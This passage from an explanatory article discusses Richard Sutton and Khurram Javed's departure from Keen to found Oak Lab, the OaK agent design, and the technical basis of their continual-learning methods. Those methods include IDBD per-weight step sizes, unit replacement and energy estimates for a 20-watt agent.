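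Sutton's essay allows for some structure, since he recommends search and learning, and planning is a kind of search. OaK also contains no facts about doors or offices. The subtasks are harder to reconcile with the essay. According to The Tech, Sutton called the idea "an insight into what our mental life is like", but in the essay he warns researchers not to rely on insights into their own thinking. Experiments could settle whether an agent learns better with built-in subtasks than without them, but nobody can run those experiments at scale until the missing parts exist.

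Beck also saw a conflict between Sutton's enthusiasm for meta-learning, or learning how to learn, and his insistence on learning at run time. Researchers usually do meta-learning by training a system on many tasks before release, which moves the work back to design time. Javed has since partly answered this, telling Sequoia Capital that earlier researchers assumed a set of training problems, whereas he and Sutton want the agent to learn how to learn from a single stream of experience. He didn't give an example of an agent that had done so.

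Goldie also objected to a remark by Sutton's colleague Joseph Modayil that squirrels become intelligent without reading the internet. Goldie said a baby squirrel is not a network with random weights, because evolution has already given it a great deal. Sutton does not object in principle to giving an agent a head start. He said on the Sequoia podcast that once one robot has learned something, people can copy it and let the copy go on learning.

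### How much of this was Keen's work?

Keen's published research overlaps with the early part of this agenda. Carmack wanted agents that learn from one stream of experience in a world that keeps changing while they decide what to do, and he wanted to score them while they were still learning, which is close to temporal uniformity. Both he and the authors behind the Alberta Plan criticized Atari agents that simply remember the last four frames. Carmack also thought options might fix his agents' jitter. *Swift-Sarsa*, which Javed wrote with Sutton, deals with the main question of step one, how a learner can work out which inputs matter.

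The Atari robot was a test of existing methods rather than a small version of OaK, and it covers much less of the plan. It learns values and chooses actions, but it has no world model, options or subtasks, and it does no planning. In some respects it goes against the plan. Sutton and colleagues had a "strong preference" for processing events fully as they happen, while the robot takes most of its training examples from a replay buffer. Steps five to seven of the plan also drop the discount on later rewards and aim for the highest average reward over time. The robot uses a discount, even though Javed and colleagues cite a paper called *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*.

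There is also no good evidence that OaK originated at Keen. The name and basic design were in the Alberta Plan by October 2022, when Sutton and his co-authors worked for the University of Alberta, Amii and DeepMind. The subtask paper came from the same three institutions. Sutton's non-profit, Openmind, also hosted the research, and Taproot Edmonton described Openmind's purpose as carrying out the Alberta Plan. Keen announced in a 2023 press release that Sutton would continue the plan there, so he may have developed parts of OaK as part of his job, but Keen has published no work on it.

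## Why did Sutton leave Keen, and what is Oak Lab?

Sutton said that he and Javed left Keen to follow a slightly different path, and later added that an independent organization could concentrate better on its research. Neither explanation includes a complaint about Carmack. Their new company, Oak Lab, is for-profit and intends to stay small. It was still raising money six days after the announcement.

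### The announcement

Both men announced the move on 13 July 2026, Sutton in a post on X. According to The Next Web, he praised Carmack and Keen, then wrote that he and Javed had "broken away to start our own startup" to take "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence".

Sutton first writes, in the passage BetaKit quotes, that Oak Lab, like Keen, believes intelligence is "created and maintained from run-time experience". He then criticizes deep learning. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes this criticism at greatest length. He thinks current methods need "fundamentally new ideas" and that researchers will have to rebuild them before the field can pursue its larger aims.

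Sutton was probably comparing Oak Lab with Keen when he called its path "slightly different", and with the whole field when he said it requires a thorough reworking of deep learning. Keen used standard deep learning in its published work, so his criticism also applies to Keen's methods, though he did not single them out.

All three outlets relied on Sutton's post and Oak Lab's website, and none quotes an interview with the founders. They report no quarrel or dispute about money. Sutton had reason to be gracious either way, since his joint paper with Carmack was due at a conference in August and he was looking for investors. His praise is therefore weak evidence that the two men got on well, but no public evidence suggests that they got on badly.

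### The wish for an independent organization

Sutton gave a further reason on 19 July, when reporters at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai asked why he was starting a company now. He said he had spent three years at another for-profit company that worked on core technology, according to *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He called the experience positive and said it had taught him that a separate organization could focus more closely on its own line of research. He does not name the company in the published answer, but the description fits Keen.

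The interview is an edited Chinese version of the conversation, so it is more reliable for the gist of what Sutton said than for his exact words. One passage has Sutton counting Openmind among companies founded the year before, but Openmind is a non-profit that opened in 2023.

Focus had also been an argument for joining Keen. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) presented the partnership as a way to bring "greater focus and urgency" to the creation of AGI. Keen probably offered more focus than DeepMind, where Sutton felt that he and his colleagues were not entirely independent. Keen had a handful of researchers, no product to support and a founder who agreed with Sutton about a great deal. But Carmack had his own research problems, including neural network design and a new Atari benchmark, and only some of them were steps in Sutton's Alberta Plan.

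### Did Sutton and Carmack disagree about method?

In his notes from May 2025, Carmack recorded one clear difference with Sutton and Modayil, who wanted to do without a replay buffer. He doubted that this could work. Fourteen months later, Oak Lab was advertising algorithms that need no buffer, while Keen's Atari robot still relied on one.

OaK also differs in giving every weight its own step size. The agent learns these step sizes by "online cross-validation", according to the abstract of Sutton's 2025 talk on the website of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Roughly, the agent makes a prediction for each new example before learning from it, so the example also tests whether earlier steps were too large or too small. Sutton was still at Keen when he gave the talk.

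Keen's robot used AdamW for most of its network. Adam and its variants also adjust the step for each weight, but they do not check whether changing the weight has improved the predictions. Lucas Nestler compared newer optimizers at Keen, so he may not have included anything like Sutton's 1992 IDBD.

But the Atari paper is poor evidence of a conflict. Javed was its first author and Sutton was a co-author, and its purpose was to test existing algorithms, even if the researchers hoped to replace them later. Nothing in the paper suggests that Carmack overruled anyone.

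Carmack also thought something was wrong with the usual way of training networks, and had questioned backpropagation in 2025, but only Sutton had a specific fix in mind. Sutton's proposal is more conservative in that it keeps backpropagation. He told Sequoia Capital that his continual version is "exactly like backprop" apart from the new random units.

Javed did the work for *Swift-Sarsa* at the University of Alberta, and Keen has published nothing on OaK. So Sutton and Javed already had a line of research largely separate from the company's published work, which may also be relevant to the departure.

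The documents suggest that Sutton and Javed wanted a company devoted entirely to this line of research, whereas at Keen it was one approach among several. Neither of them has said this, but the inference fits both of Sutton's stated reasons, the slightly different path and the closer focus.

The disagreement about replay buffers does not explain the timing, because it was at least fourteen months old when they left. Carmack had called such differences "healthy", and they had not kept the men from working together. Investor interest may have mattered more. In the Shanghai interview, Sutton said the market was urgently looking for the next breakthrough after language models and that interest in learning from experience was obvious. If he was right, 2026 was a good year to raise money for the idea, and he may have waited for such a moment or simply noticed it.

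### Keen after the departure

Carmack has made no known public reply to the announcement, though he may have replied in private. There has been no known news of Keen's research plans since July 2026.

Keen has lost both the scientist who was to lead its work on the principles of intelligence and the first author of its main paper. Carmack named six researchers in his May 2025 slides. If nobody else has joined or left since then, four remain: Carmack, Modayil, Gloria Kennickell and Nestler.

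The reports of the launch name only Sutton and Javed as founders. Modayil might have seemed a likely third, since he had worked with Sutton at DeepMind and Openmind and shared his preference for learning without a buffer.

### From student to co-founder

Javed became Sutton's doctoral student without planning to. He told Sequoia Capital that he had finished a master's degree under someone else and intended to go into industry. After somebody mentioned his work in a meeting that Sutton attended, he soon joined a joint project. He applied for the doctorate only after about six months, when they had made enough progress to turn the project into a thesis proposal. Sutton said on the podcast that he didn't think he was particularly good at choosing students and was sometimes just lucky.

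Much of Oak Lab's program comes from their work together. Javed wrote up the big world hypothesis, and *SwiftTD* and *Swift-Sarsa* are both about giving credit to the right inputs. At Keen he also learned what it takes to keep a conventional agent running on a real machine for hours, which should help him judge what a new algorithm has to beat.

It is unclear whether he has finished his doctorate. Sequoia introduces him as Sutton's former student, but *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), a Chinese report on Sutton's Shanghai lecture, describes him as a doctoral researcher at the University of Alberta.

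The Decoder places Oak Lab in Toronto. BetaKit gives no city but ran the story in its coverage of the Prairies, which include Alberta, where Sutton's university is. He stayed in Edmonton while working for Keen in Dallas, and may stay there even if Oak Lab is in Toronto.

### A deliberately small team

On the podcast, Javed said that Oak Lab was hiring but that he and Sutton already had most of the first team in mind. They want people who have thought about these ideas for a long time. The company will start small and "slowly grow to maybe a handful or two or three", which is five to fifteen people if a handful is five. Keen had five people when Sutton joined, so Oak Lab could become larger than Keen.

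Javed wants to grow slowly because he thinks the company is working in a new paradigm. "Everyone we hire has to come to see what we see", he said, and not everyone does. Sutton wants the team to be "super aligned" so its members can work together productively.

Oak Lab plans to hire people who already share the founders' outlook. Such a team will waste little time arguing about the basics, but it may be slow to notice if a shared assumption is wrong. In 2023 Sutton and Carmack both complained about this kind of uniformity in the rest of the industry. At Keen, Sutton had a colleague who doubted that agents could do without stored experience. Oak Lab may have to look outside the lab for that kind of criticism.

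Javed doesn't expect the big laboratories to do this work because he thinks the field is stuck in a local minimum, a solution that is better than any similar one but not the best available. Researchers would have to accept worse results for a while to get out, which laboratories that depend on a product can't do. Carmack had used nearly the same metaphor in 2023.

The argument may explain why Sutton and Javed did not join OpenAI or Google, but not why they left Keen, which also had no product and did not want one soon. It also leaves investors with a difficulty, because if results have to get worse before they improve, early failures won't show whether the founders are right or wrong. Javed didn't offer a way to tell, but Sutton gave a rough deadline, saying he hopes to have a "massively superior" form of continual deep learning "in the next couple years".

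### What Oak Lab might sell

Sequoia's Alfred Lin asked what kind of company Oak Lab would be if everything went right. Sutton said it would build the OaK design, with agents that learn continually and plan using abstractions they have formed themselves. He said the result would be "sort of true intelligence", and he found it hard to imagine exactly what would happen after that.

The conversation nevertheless contains hints of possible products. Sutton mentioned a phone or computer assistant that gradually learns what its user wants, and software that learns from experience how to route data through the internet. Javed talked about coding assistants. Cursor, a company that makes one, updates its model with pooled data from many users. He considers this real but inefficient continual learning. He would rather teach his own copy something very specific without having to "fight with 100,000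 other people" over what it learns.

That would be a different business from selling access to one shared model. It could also be expensive, because Oak Lab would have to store and update a separate set of weights for each customer. A model with a trillion weights, the size Oak Lab eventually has in mind, takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight. The efficiency of the company's algorithms therefore matters commercially as well as scientifically.

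Oak Lab probably couldn't sell its methods as an improvement to existing models either. Javed said that developers couldn't start using the algorithms to update a finished language model, because the algorithms learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge. Developers would have to train a new model from the beginning.

When asked for the most radical thing the company was attempting, Sutton rejected the word "radical" because he thinks his own views are ordinary and the rest of the field is "weird". He said the most ambitious thing was a mind that knows about both small things, such as muscle movements, and large ones, such as flying to another city, and that keeps this knowledge correct by itself. People check a language model's knowledge during training and then freeze it, he said, but a mind that never stops changing has to remain coherent without their help.

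According to 胡, Sutton admitted in his Shanghai lecture that nobody can build OaK yet and said that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years. In an interview that day, he put the industry's median estimate at 2040 but thought AGI could come ten years earlier or twenty years later. The early ends of these ranges put AGI in about 2030 or 2031. The goals he and Carmack announced in 2023 were also for about 2030, but only for a prototype or a set of algorithms, so Sutton has not necessarily become less optimistic.

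### A company beside a non-profit

Sutton is keeping Openmind, his non-profit research institute. He told reporters in Shanghai that Openmind and Oak Lab complement each other because both aim to understand how intelligence works and share that understanding with the world. According to 金, Sutton favors openness because more people benefit when knowledge spreads, and because transparency reduces the risk of misuse. The second reason is open to dispute, since publishing a method also makes it available to people who would misuse it.

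He wants a company as well because advanced research needs large resources. He said that no technical secret lasts forever, but he thinks a company has to protect some of its core ideas with patents for a time so that it can sell them and fund more research.

Openmind, by contrast, promised not to seek intellectual property rights. If Sutton found a better way to set step sizes, Openmind would publish it at once, while Oak Lab might want to patent it first. He doesn't explain in the interview how he would decide which of them gets the idea. The same question could have come up while he worked for Keen, but now he is a founder of both Openmind and Oak Lab. Oak Lab has, however, published a research post about its learning algorithm.

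Openmind and a Chinese company, Tashan Technology (他山科技), also have a robot project in Beijing that Sutton calls a "robot kindergarten". He said manufacturers usually design robots to carry out instructions precisely, and such robots break easily if they have to learn by trial and error. The partners want robots that can experiment for months instead of days, much as small children spend years learning to walk and grasp objects. Keen's researchers worked on the same problem when they made their Atari robot more durable, and the Beijing project lets Sutton continue that kind of work without Keen.

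Sutton has commitments outside Oak Lab. A 2024 copy of his Amii profile lists him as the institute's chief scientific advisor, a professor at the University of Alberta, the head of a laboratory there and a senior fellow of CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. The July 2026 report on his Shanghai lecture still lists him as an Alberta professor, and the reports of Oak Lab's launch do not mention him resigning from Amii or CIFAR. If he keeps all these posts, his own time will be as divided as before, so the focus he wants must be the organization's.

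### Who is paying for it?

Sutton told the reporters in Shanghai that fundraising for Oak Lab was going well but that no agreement was final. He did not name any investors or give an amount.

One possible investor is Sequoia Capital, which invested in Keen in 2022. On Sequoia's podcast, Sutton said that nobody can produce artificial data about what other people are thinking. He used his hosts as an example, saying he cared what they were thinking because "I talked to you guys about investing today". The remark shows that they discussed an investment, but not that Sequoia made one. It is also a reason not to treat the episode as a fully independent examination of the company, although the hosts did press him on several points.

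### LeCun's and Silver's companies

The Next Web compares Oak Lab with two other new ventures by well-known researchers who want machines to learn more as children do. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, has bet $1 billion on world models instead of larger chatbots. David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, has chosen "a different route", which the article does not describe.

Sutton sees LeCun as at least a partial ally. While in Shanghai, he named LeCun's company as one of those that concentrate on learning from experience. But in his lecture there, he criticized much of the current work on world models. He said that developers were building low-level simulators of physics, which he called an extremely narrow idea of what a model is. In his view, a person's model of the world should help them answer a question like "If I take this job, will I be happy?" 胡 does not report that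 Sutton mentioned LeCun when he made this criticism. It would apply to LeCun's company only if its models mainly predict physical detail.

Silver, a former student of Sutton's, is closer to him personally. "David Silver picked me", Sutton said on the podcast. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which learned without human games, made Sutton feel "vindicated", but he also pointed out that they could plan without first learning a model, because the rules of Go already determine what follows from each move. Nobody can supply such rules for the everyday world, so an agent has to learn its own model of it.

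LeCun's $1 billion is 50 times what Keen raised in 2022. Sutton has not said how much Oak Lab wants to raise, but a company of five to fifteen people would need far less for salaries. It should also need less for computers if its algorithms are as efficient as the founders expect.

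## How does Oak Lab propose to learn with so little computing power?

Oak Lab wants an agent to learn from each moment as it happens and then discard the raw data. To make this work, its founders propose two changes to ordinary neural networks. The agent learns a separate step size for every weight, and the network keeps replacing its least useful units with new random ones. According to The Decoder, the long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

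Sutton has long been unhappy with the standard method. In the mid-1980s, when backpropagation was new, he argued in *Two Problems with Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures for Networks* that it might learn slowly because it always takes the steepest way down. In a ravine, that way leads toward the opposite wall, so the learner zigzags instead of following the floor. He also pointed out that the units a network has found most useful are the ones most likely to change when a new example arrives.

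### The trouble with a shared step size

Oak Lab's first research post is about noise. According to The Next Web, Sutton and Javed argue that an agent can predict some of what it experiences, but much of the rest is noise, and SGD treats the two alike. The drifting red-car weight in the commuting example is an instance of this.

One irrelevant input does little harm, but a large number of them limits how fast the agent can learn anything. Suppose every input equals 1. Each weight then moves by the step size times the error, and the prediction moves by the sum of these changes. With three inputs and a step size of 0.1, one update removes 30% of the error. With 30 inputs, the same update moves the prediction by three times the error, which leaves an error twice as large in the opposite direction. Reducing the step size for every weight prevents this, but then the agent takes longer to learn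 about rain.

*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Dogan, 2026) independently supports part of the argument. Dogan studied a small network that learned to imitate a "teacher" whose output depended on only a few directions in the input. SGD also changed the weights in the other directions, which made the network worse on new data. In simulations, freezing those weights improved the network. But Dogan knew which directions were irrelevant, which an agent would have to find out.

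*How Neural Networks Learn the Support* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) found that SGD with small random batches shrinks the first-layer weights of irrelevant inputs to zero, so it is too strong to say that SGD can't separate signal from noise. Oak Lab's complaint is compatible with this finding if it is about how much a weight moves around its average. The red-car weight also averages zero, but it keeps moving as long as the agent makes errors, and in a changing world the agent will always make some.

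### How IDBD works

Oak Lab's remedy starts from Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta, or IDBD, which Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, designed for a linear predictor. The predictor multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds up the results. The error δ is the correct value minus the prediction. After each example, IDBD makes four calculations for every input i:

β_i ← β_i + θ δ x_i h_i

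α_i = exp(β_i)

w_i ← w_i + α_i δ x_i

h_i ← h_i × max(0, 1 − α_i x_i²) + α_i δ x_i

The line for w is the ordinary learning rule, except that each weight has its own step size α. IDBD stores β, the logarithm of α, and calculates α from it, so α stays positive and a given change in β always changes α by the same percentage.

The number h is a record of how the weight has moved recently. It is large if the weight has kept moving in one direction, and close to zero if the weight has moved back and forth. The "max" term makes older movements fade from this record.

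The line for β compares the newest correction, δx, with this record. If they have the same sign, the earlier steps were too short, so the step size grows. If they have opposite signs, the earlier steps were too long, so the step size shrinks. The meta-step size θ sets how fast the step size changes.

The same line also follows from gradient descent on the step sizes. The record h approximates how much higher the weight would now be, per unit of β, if β had been slightly higher all along. The prediction would then have been higher by x × h, and half the squared error would have been lower by δ × x × h. Changing β in proportion to δ × x × h therefore moves it in the direction that reduces the error.

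The line for h comes from applying the same reasoning to the weight. A larger step size adds αδx to the weight's movement today. But the weight would already have been different by h, which would have changed today's error and taken αx²h off the correction. IDBD ignores the effect of one input's step size on the other weights. Tracking those effects too would require a million numbers for a thousand inputs.

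Sutton already described this as a form of cross-validation in 1992, the term he later used for OaK's step sizes.

For example, the commuting agent predicts how many minutes longer than usual the trip will take. On each of four rainy days, the delay is ten minutes and the rain input is 1. The second input is 1 if the car in front is red and −1 if it isn't, and it happens to alternate from day to day. Both weights start at 0, both step sizes at 0.1, and θ is 0.01.

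| Day | Red-car input | Error | Step size, rain | Step size, red car | New weight, rain | New weight, red car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −1 | 10.0 | 0.111 | 0.090 | 2.11 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.8 | 0.129 | 0.091 | 3.11 | 0.80 |
| 4 | −1 | 7.7 | 0.159 | 0.086 | 4.34 | 0.14 |

On the first day h is zero, so the step sizes stay the same and both weights rise by 1. On the second day the two weights cancel in the prediction, and the error is 10 again. The correction for rain has the same sign as its record, so its β rises by 0.01 × 10 × 1 = 0.1, which makes the step size about 10% larger. The correction for the red car has the opposite sign from its record, so its step size shrinks by about 10%.

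By the fourth day, the step size for rain is almost twice the red car's. The rain weight has reached 4.3, whereas a fixed step size of 0.1 would have taken it only to 3.6. If the cars came in random order, the red car's step size would sometimes grow by chance.

The large step size for rain will also shrink once its weight is close to 10, because the remaining errors will then push the weight up and down. A small step size can therefore belong either to a useless input or to an important one that the agent has already learned. The Next Web writes that the method rewards only signals that predict something, which leaves out the second case.

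This is also why Sutton considers separate step sizes the first part of a cure for catastrophic forgetting. He told Sequoia Capital that most weights in such a network would have tiny step sizes, so training on a new example would not destroy them.

The protection also slows learning when something well established changes. Suppose the step size for rain has fallen to 0.001, and roadworks then add another ten minutes to every rainy trip. With the same θ, the step size would take about ten weeks of rainy days to get back to 0.1, because a weight that hardly moves also builds up its record h slowly. A larger θ would shorten the wait but make the step sizes less stable.

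Sutton also applied the idea to psychology. In *Adaptation of Cue-Specific Learning Rates in Network Models of Human Category Learning* (1992), Gluck, Glauthier and Sutton used separate learning rates to model how people learn which cues deserve attention.

### Why Adam does not do the same job

Adam, the optimizer that Keen found hard to beat, also gives every weight its own step size. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, compared Adam with IDBD on very simple problems.

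In one problem, from Sutton's 1992 paper, the predictor has 20 inputs, all random numbers from the same distribution. Fifteen are irrelevant, so their correct weights are always 0. The correct weights of the other five are 1 or −1, and one of the five changes sign after every 20 examples. A good learner needs large step sizes for these five weights and tiny ones for the rest.

Degris and colleagues also ran an "oracle", a version of SGD set from the start to leave the correct 15 weights at zero. Across 200,000 examples, IDBD did as well as the oracle. Ordinary SGD did much worse, and Adam did slightly worse than SGD, even with the best settings the researchers found for each. RMSProp, the simpler method on which Adam builds, did no better than Adam.

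They also tried a version with two inputs, for which the best step sizes are 0 and about 0.33. IDBD consistently moved the step sizes toward these values. RMSProp mostly raised or lowered both together, and in two of three runs they ended farther from the best values than they started.

RMSProp divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which it calculates from their squares. Squaring removes the sign. In the commuting example, the corrections for rain are 10, 10, 7.8 and 7.7, while those for the red car are 10, −10, 7.8 and −7.7. The squares are identical, so RMSProp would give both weights the same step size. Adam also smooths the gradients by averaging recent ones, but it sets its step sizes in the same way.

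In another test, the learner had to follow a single number that drifted at random, with measurement noise on top. The speed of the drift, σ, changed every 50,000 steps. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best step size is:

α* = (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²)) / 2

This gives an optimal step size of about 0.10 for a slow drift of σ = 0.1, 0.62 for σ = 1, and 0.91 for σ = 3. IDBD followed these changes closely. Faster drift caused larger errors, and because RMSProp divides by the size of the errors, its step size shrank when it should have grown.

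These results show a real difference between the methods, but the problems strongly favor IDBD. Adam is useful when gradients differ greatly in size between weights, as they do in deep networks. Here all the inputs had the same spread, so Adam had nothing to correct. Both problems are also linear, so they do not test how a network builds its own features.

Degris and colleagues acknowledged IDBD's main weakness, which is that the best meta-step size depends heavily on the scale of the quantity being predicted. When they repeated the 20-input problem with correct weights of ±0.1 and ±10 instead of ±1, the best meta-step size shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for SGD stayed the same. IDBD is so sensitive because it multiplies the error by h, which consists of past errors, so the change in β grows with the square of the error. Measuring the commute in seconds instead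 of minutes would require a very different θ.

A researcher who adopts IDBD to avoid choosing a step size therefore has to choose another number, which may be harder to get right. The University of Alberta's undated project page *Parameter-free Step-size Adaptation* reports that every earlier method had at least one such number and that no single setting worked acceptably on all tasks. In 2012 Sutton, Degris and two colleagues proposed Autostep, a version intended to need no tuning. The 2024 paper recommends combining IDBD with scaling like Adam's.

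### NetworkIDBD and its predecessors

Oak Lab calls its version for neural networks NetworkIDBD. According to The Next Web, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in Sutton and Javed's tests, while SGD was overwhelmed by noise. The article does not describe the tests or give any figures from them, so it leaves open how large the networks were, how carefully the two men tuned SGD, and whether they compared NetworkIDBD with a well-tuned Adam. According to the article, they consider Adam no better than SGD at separating signal from noise.

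The calculation is harder in a neural network. In a linear predictor, every weight affects the prediction directly, so a single number h is enough. In a network, an early weight acts through all the layers above it, whose weights are also changing. An input that seems irrelevant today may also become useful once the network builds the right feature from it, as the color red would if the city painted its snowplows red.

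Researchers have tried to extend IDBD to networks before. Nicol Schraudolph did so in 1999 with stochastic meta-descent. In *Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction* (2019), Jacobsen, Schlegel and colleagues wrote that several methods of this family were hard to extend beyond linear predictors because their derivations were heuristic. Their method, AdaGain, adjusts the step sizes to keep the gradients small instead of to reduce the prediction error directly. According to Degris and colleagues, AdaGain combined with RMSProp could outperform other methods in a continual learning task.

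Stability has been a problem for other designs too. *Neural Network Training via Stochastic Alternating Minimization with Trainable Step Sizes* (2025) describes a method in which a separate model proposes a step size for each weight. In one variant, the learned step sizes became unstable and oscillated, so the final method mixes each proposed step size with the previous one.

In January 2024, Degris, Javed, Sutton and colleagues called practical step-size optimization for deep networks in continual learning an open research question. NetworkIDBD may be Javed and Sutton's answer, but outsiders would need the test results to judge it. Their best-documented successes, *SwiftTD* and *Swift-Sarsa*, use linear predictors.

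*SwiftTD* partly solves IDBD's instability. Javed and colleagues combined separate step sizes with a limit on the rate of learning, which prevents the overshooting that occurs when 30 weights all move at once. They reported that it predicted more accurately than existing temporal-difference algorithms.

Another group is trying to improve on backpropagation by using more computing power. In *Dust*, Dahal, Mandal and colleagues (2026) make small random changes to the outputs of a network's units and observe which changes improve its predictions. Their method came close to backpropagation in training language models, though with substantially more computation, and did better in several settings. *Dust* cites "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to prefer brute-force search as computers improve. Sutton would probably agree that a method should benefit from more computing power, but Oak Lab's goal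 also requires it to work with very little.

### Replacing useless units

Separate step sizes control how fast the existing weights change, but they don't give a network new features. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that following gradients is too slow a way to get them, because the network then moves only in directions already known to help. He wants to add "generate and test", in which the network produces new units at random and keeps those that prove useful.

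An ordinary network gets random weights only once, before training begins. Sutton attributes loss of plasticity to training gradually using up this initial variety. Continual backpropagation restores the variety by adding new random units, which backpropagation then tests by adjusting them.

The version that Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024 chooses which units to replace by scoring each one on the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over time. A unit with a low score contributes little to the layer above it, so removing it does little damage. The new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it has no effect on the network's answers. The zero weights would also give it the lowest possible score, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while.

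In the main experiment, this prevented the decline seen in ordinary networks over 2,000 picture tasks. But a network can remain good at learning new things and still forget old ones, and replacing units could make forgetting worse. Suppose the commuting agent has a unit that responds only to snow. Its output is zero all summer, so its average score falls, and the algorithm may have replaced it by winter.

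IDBD, by contrast, preserves the agent's knowledge about snow until the next snowfall, because none of the four calculations changes an input's weight, step size or record while that input is zero. Combining the two methods therefore requires a way to distinguish a useless unit from one that will be useful again. Sutton said on the podcast that the two parts have to be put together "really well", but he did not explain how.

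### Learning from each moment once

BetaKit reports that Oak Lab's website presents learning without a replay buffer as a way to save computing power and energy. Temporal-difference learning originally worked without one, and deep reinforcement learning later moved toward training on batches of stored experience.

An agent that stores nothing still has to connect a reward with what happened a little earlier. *SwiftTD* builds on a method that does this with eligibility traces. The agent keeps one extra number e for each weight, which rises when the weight's input is active and then fades:

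e_i ← γ λ e_i + x_i

w_i ← w_i + α_i δ e_i

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls any further fading of the trace. The actual method adds a correction to these rules. In Keen's Atari robot, an action takes about five camera frames to reach the game. If γλ is 0.9, the trace of an input from five frames ago is still 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its original size. A reward that arrives now can therefore change the weight of that input, even though the agent no longer has the image.

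How much computation this saves depends on which system it is compared with. Keen's robot uses each example about four times, so an otherwise identical agent that used each one once would do a quarter of the learning work and need no memory for the buffer. But a fourfold saving is much smaller than the "orders of magnitude" that, according to The Next Web, Oak Lab promises.

Larger savings are possible when the alternative is to retrain a whole language model, because most of that computation goes into relearning what the old model knew. An agent that could learn only the new material, without damaging what it already knew, might well need a hundredth or a thousandth of the computation. Most of that saving would come from solving catastrophic forgetting, and much less from doing without a buffer.

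Without replay, forgetting is also harder to prevent, because only the step sizes protect old knowledge. The agent also gets only one chance to learn from a rare event. A driver who sees black ice once a year would probably benefit from thinking about it more than once. OaK's planner could partly compensate, because an agent can learn from imagined experience that its world model generates, but planning also takes computation.

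The published evidence does not settle whether the approach works at scale. *Swift-Sarsa* needed no buffer, but its task was much simpler than the Atari games that Keen's robot learned using a buffer. An algorithm that learns from each moment once could still be valuable on small devices that can't store their raw data, or where privacy rules forbid storing it, even if it learned somewhat more slowly than an algorithm with a buffer.

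### A trillion weights on 20 watts

Alfred Lin of Sequoia called the 20-watt goal ambitious. Javed agreed and said it is "also impossible" with current technology. He thought just storing a trillion weights in present-day memory would probably take more than 20 watts. But he expected hardware to improve, and thought the goal could be within reach in five to ten years with the right algorithms.

Sutton supported this with a quick calculation. If computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will double 6.7 times in ten years, an improvement of about 100 times. So an agent that will run on 20 watts in ten years should be able to run on 2,000 watts today. Javed said the right algorithm could do even better now, but neither he nor Sutton mentioned a measurement.

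The calculation works for ten years but not for five. In five years, efficiency would double only 3.3 times, about a tenfold improvement, so today's version would have to run on 200 watts. The result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Sutton called the trend Moore's law, but that was originally an observation about the number of transistors on a chip, and energy efficiency needn't improve as fast. If it doubles every 30 months, it will improve 16-fold in ten years, and the agent would have to run on 320 watts today.

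A rough estimate of the power needed to move the weights in and out of memory gives an idea of how hard this is. The estimate assumes that each weight takes up one byte, so a trillion weights are 8 trillion bits, and that the agent acts 15 times a second, like Keen's robot. It also assumes that moving one bit takes 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a plausible round figure for the fast memory in today's AI computers. A watt is one joule per second.

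A learning agent that uses IDBD stores two extra numbers, β and h, with each weight w, so each update reads three numbers and writes three back. Adam also stores two extra numbers per weight, so IDBD is no worse than standard training in this respect, but it needs three times as much memory as a frozen model.

| What the agent does | Power for memory traffic | Energy per bit that 20 watts would allow |
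|---|---|---|
| Reads every weight once a second | 32 watts | 2.5 picojoules |
| Reads every weight 15 times a second | 480 watts | 0.17 picojoules |
| Updates every weight with IDBD 15 times a second | 2,880 watts | 0.028 picojoules |

The figure in the last row is only about 1.4 times Sutton's 2,000 watts, which makes his figure for today somewhat plausible. But the estimate leaves out the power needed for arithmetic, eligibility traces, planning and keeping the data in memory. It also assumes one byte per number, and very small step sizes may need more precision.

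Cutting power from 2,880 watts to 20 requires a 144-fold improvement, which would take about 11 years at Sutton's rate. But the energy needed to move data has generally fallen more slowly than the energy needed for arithmetic. If it halved every five years, the same improvement would take 36 years.

The best objection to this estimate is that an agent doesn't have to use every weight at every moment. Someone driving home doesn't need their knowledge of chess, for example. Some large language models already use only a fraction of their weights for each word. IDBD is well suited to this because a weight whose input is zero needs no update. If only 1% of the weights were active at any moment, the power used by the memory traffic in the last row would fall from 2,880 watts to about 29, even with today's memory. The agent would still need a way to find the right 1% with little computation.

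A tiny step size doesn't save energy in the same way. If the input is active, the agent still has to read and update the three numbers, however little the weight changes. Eligibility traces also keep a weight in use for a while after its input returns to zero. So the savings depend on having few active inputs, which separate step sizes do not guarantee.

Sparse updating could also save power on storage, according to Javed. Ordinary working memory uses power constantly to keep its contents. Flash memory, used in phones and memory sticks, keeps data without power, but its cells wear out with rewriting. A cell that survives 10,000 rewrites would last 11 minutes at 15 updates a second. An agent could keep its inactive weights in flash memory and copy them into working memory when needed, as long as it did not have to switch between subjects too often.

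The Next Web contrasts the 20-watt agent with models that train in data centers drawing megawatts. But many people share one trained model, while Oak Lab's agents would each learn separately. Suppose a training run draws 100 megawatts for 100 days and the model then serves 100 million people. Each person's share of the training energy is 2.4 kilowatt-hours, which a 20-watt agent would use in five days. The shared model also needs power to answer questions, so the 20-watt agent could still use less energy over its lifetime than one person's share of the model, but the difference would be much smaller than that between watts and megawatts.

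## How well does Sutton's case against language models stand up in 2026?

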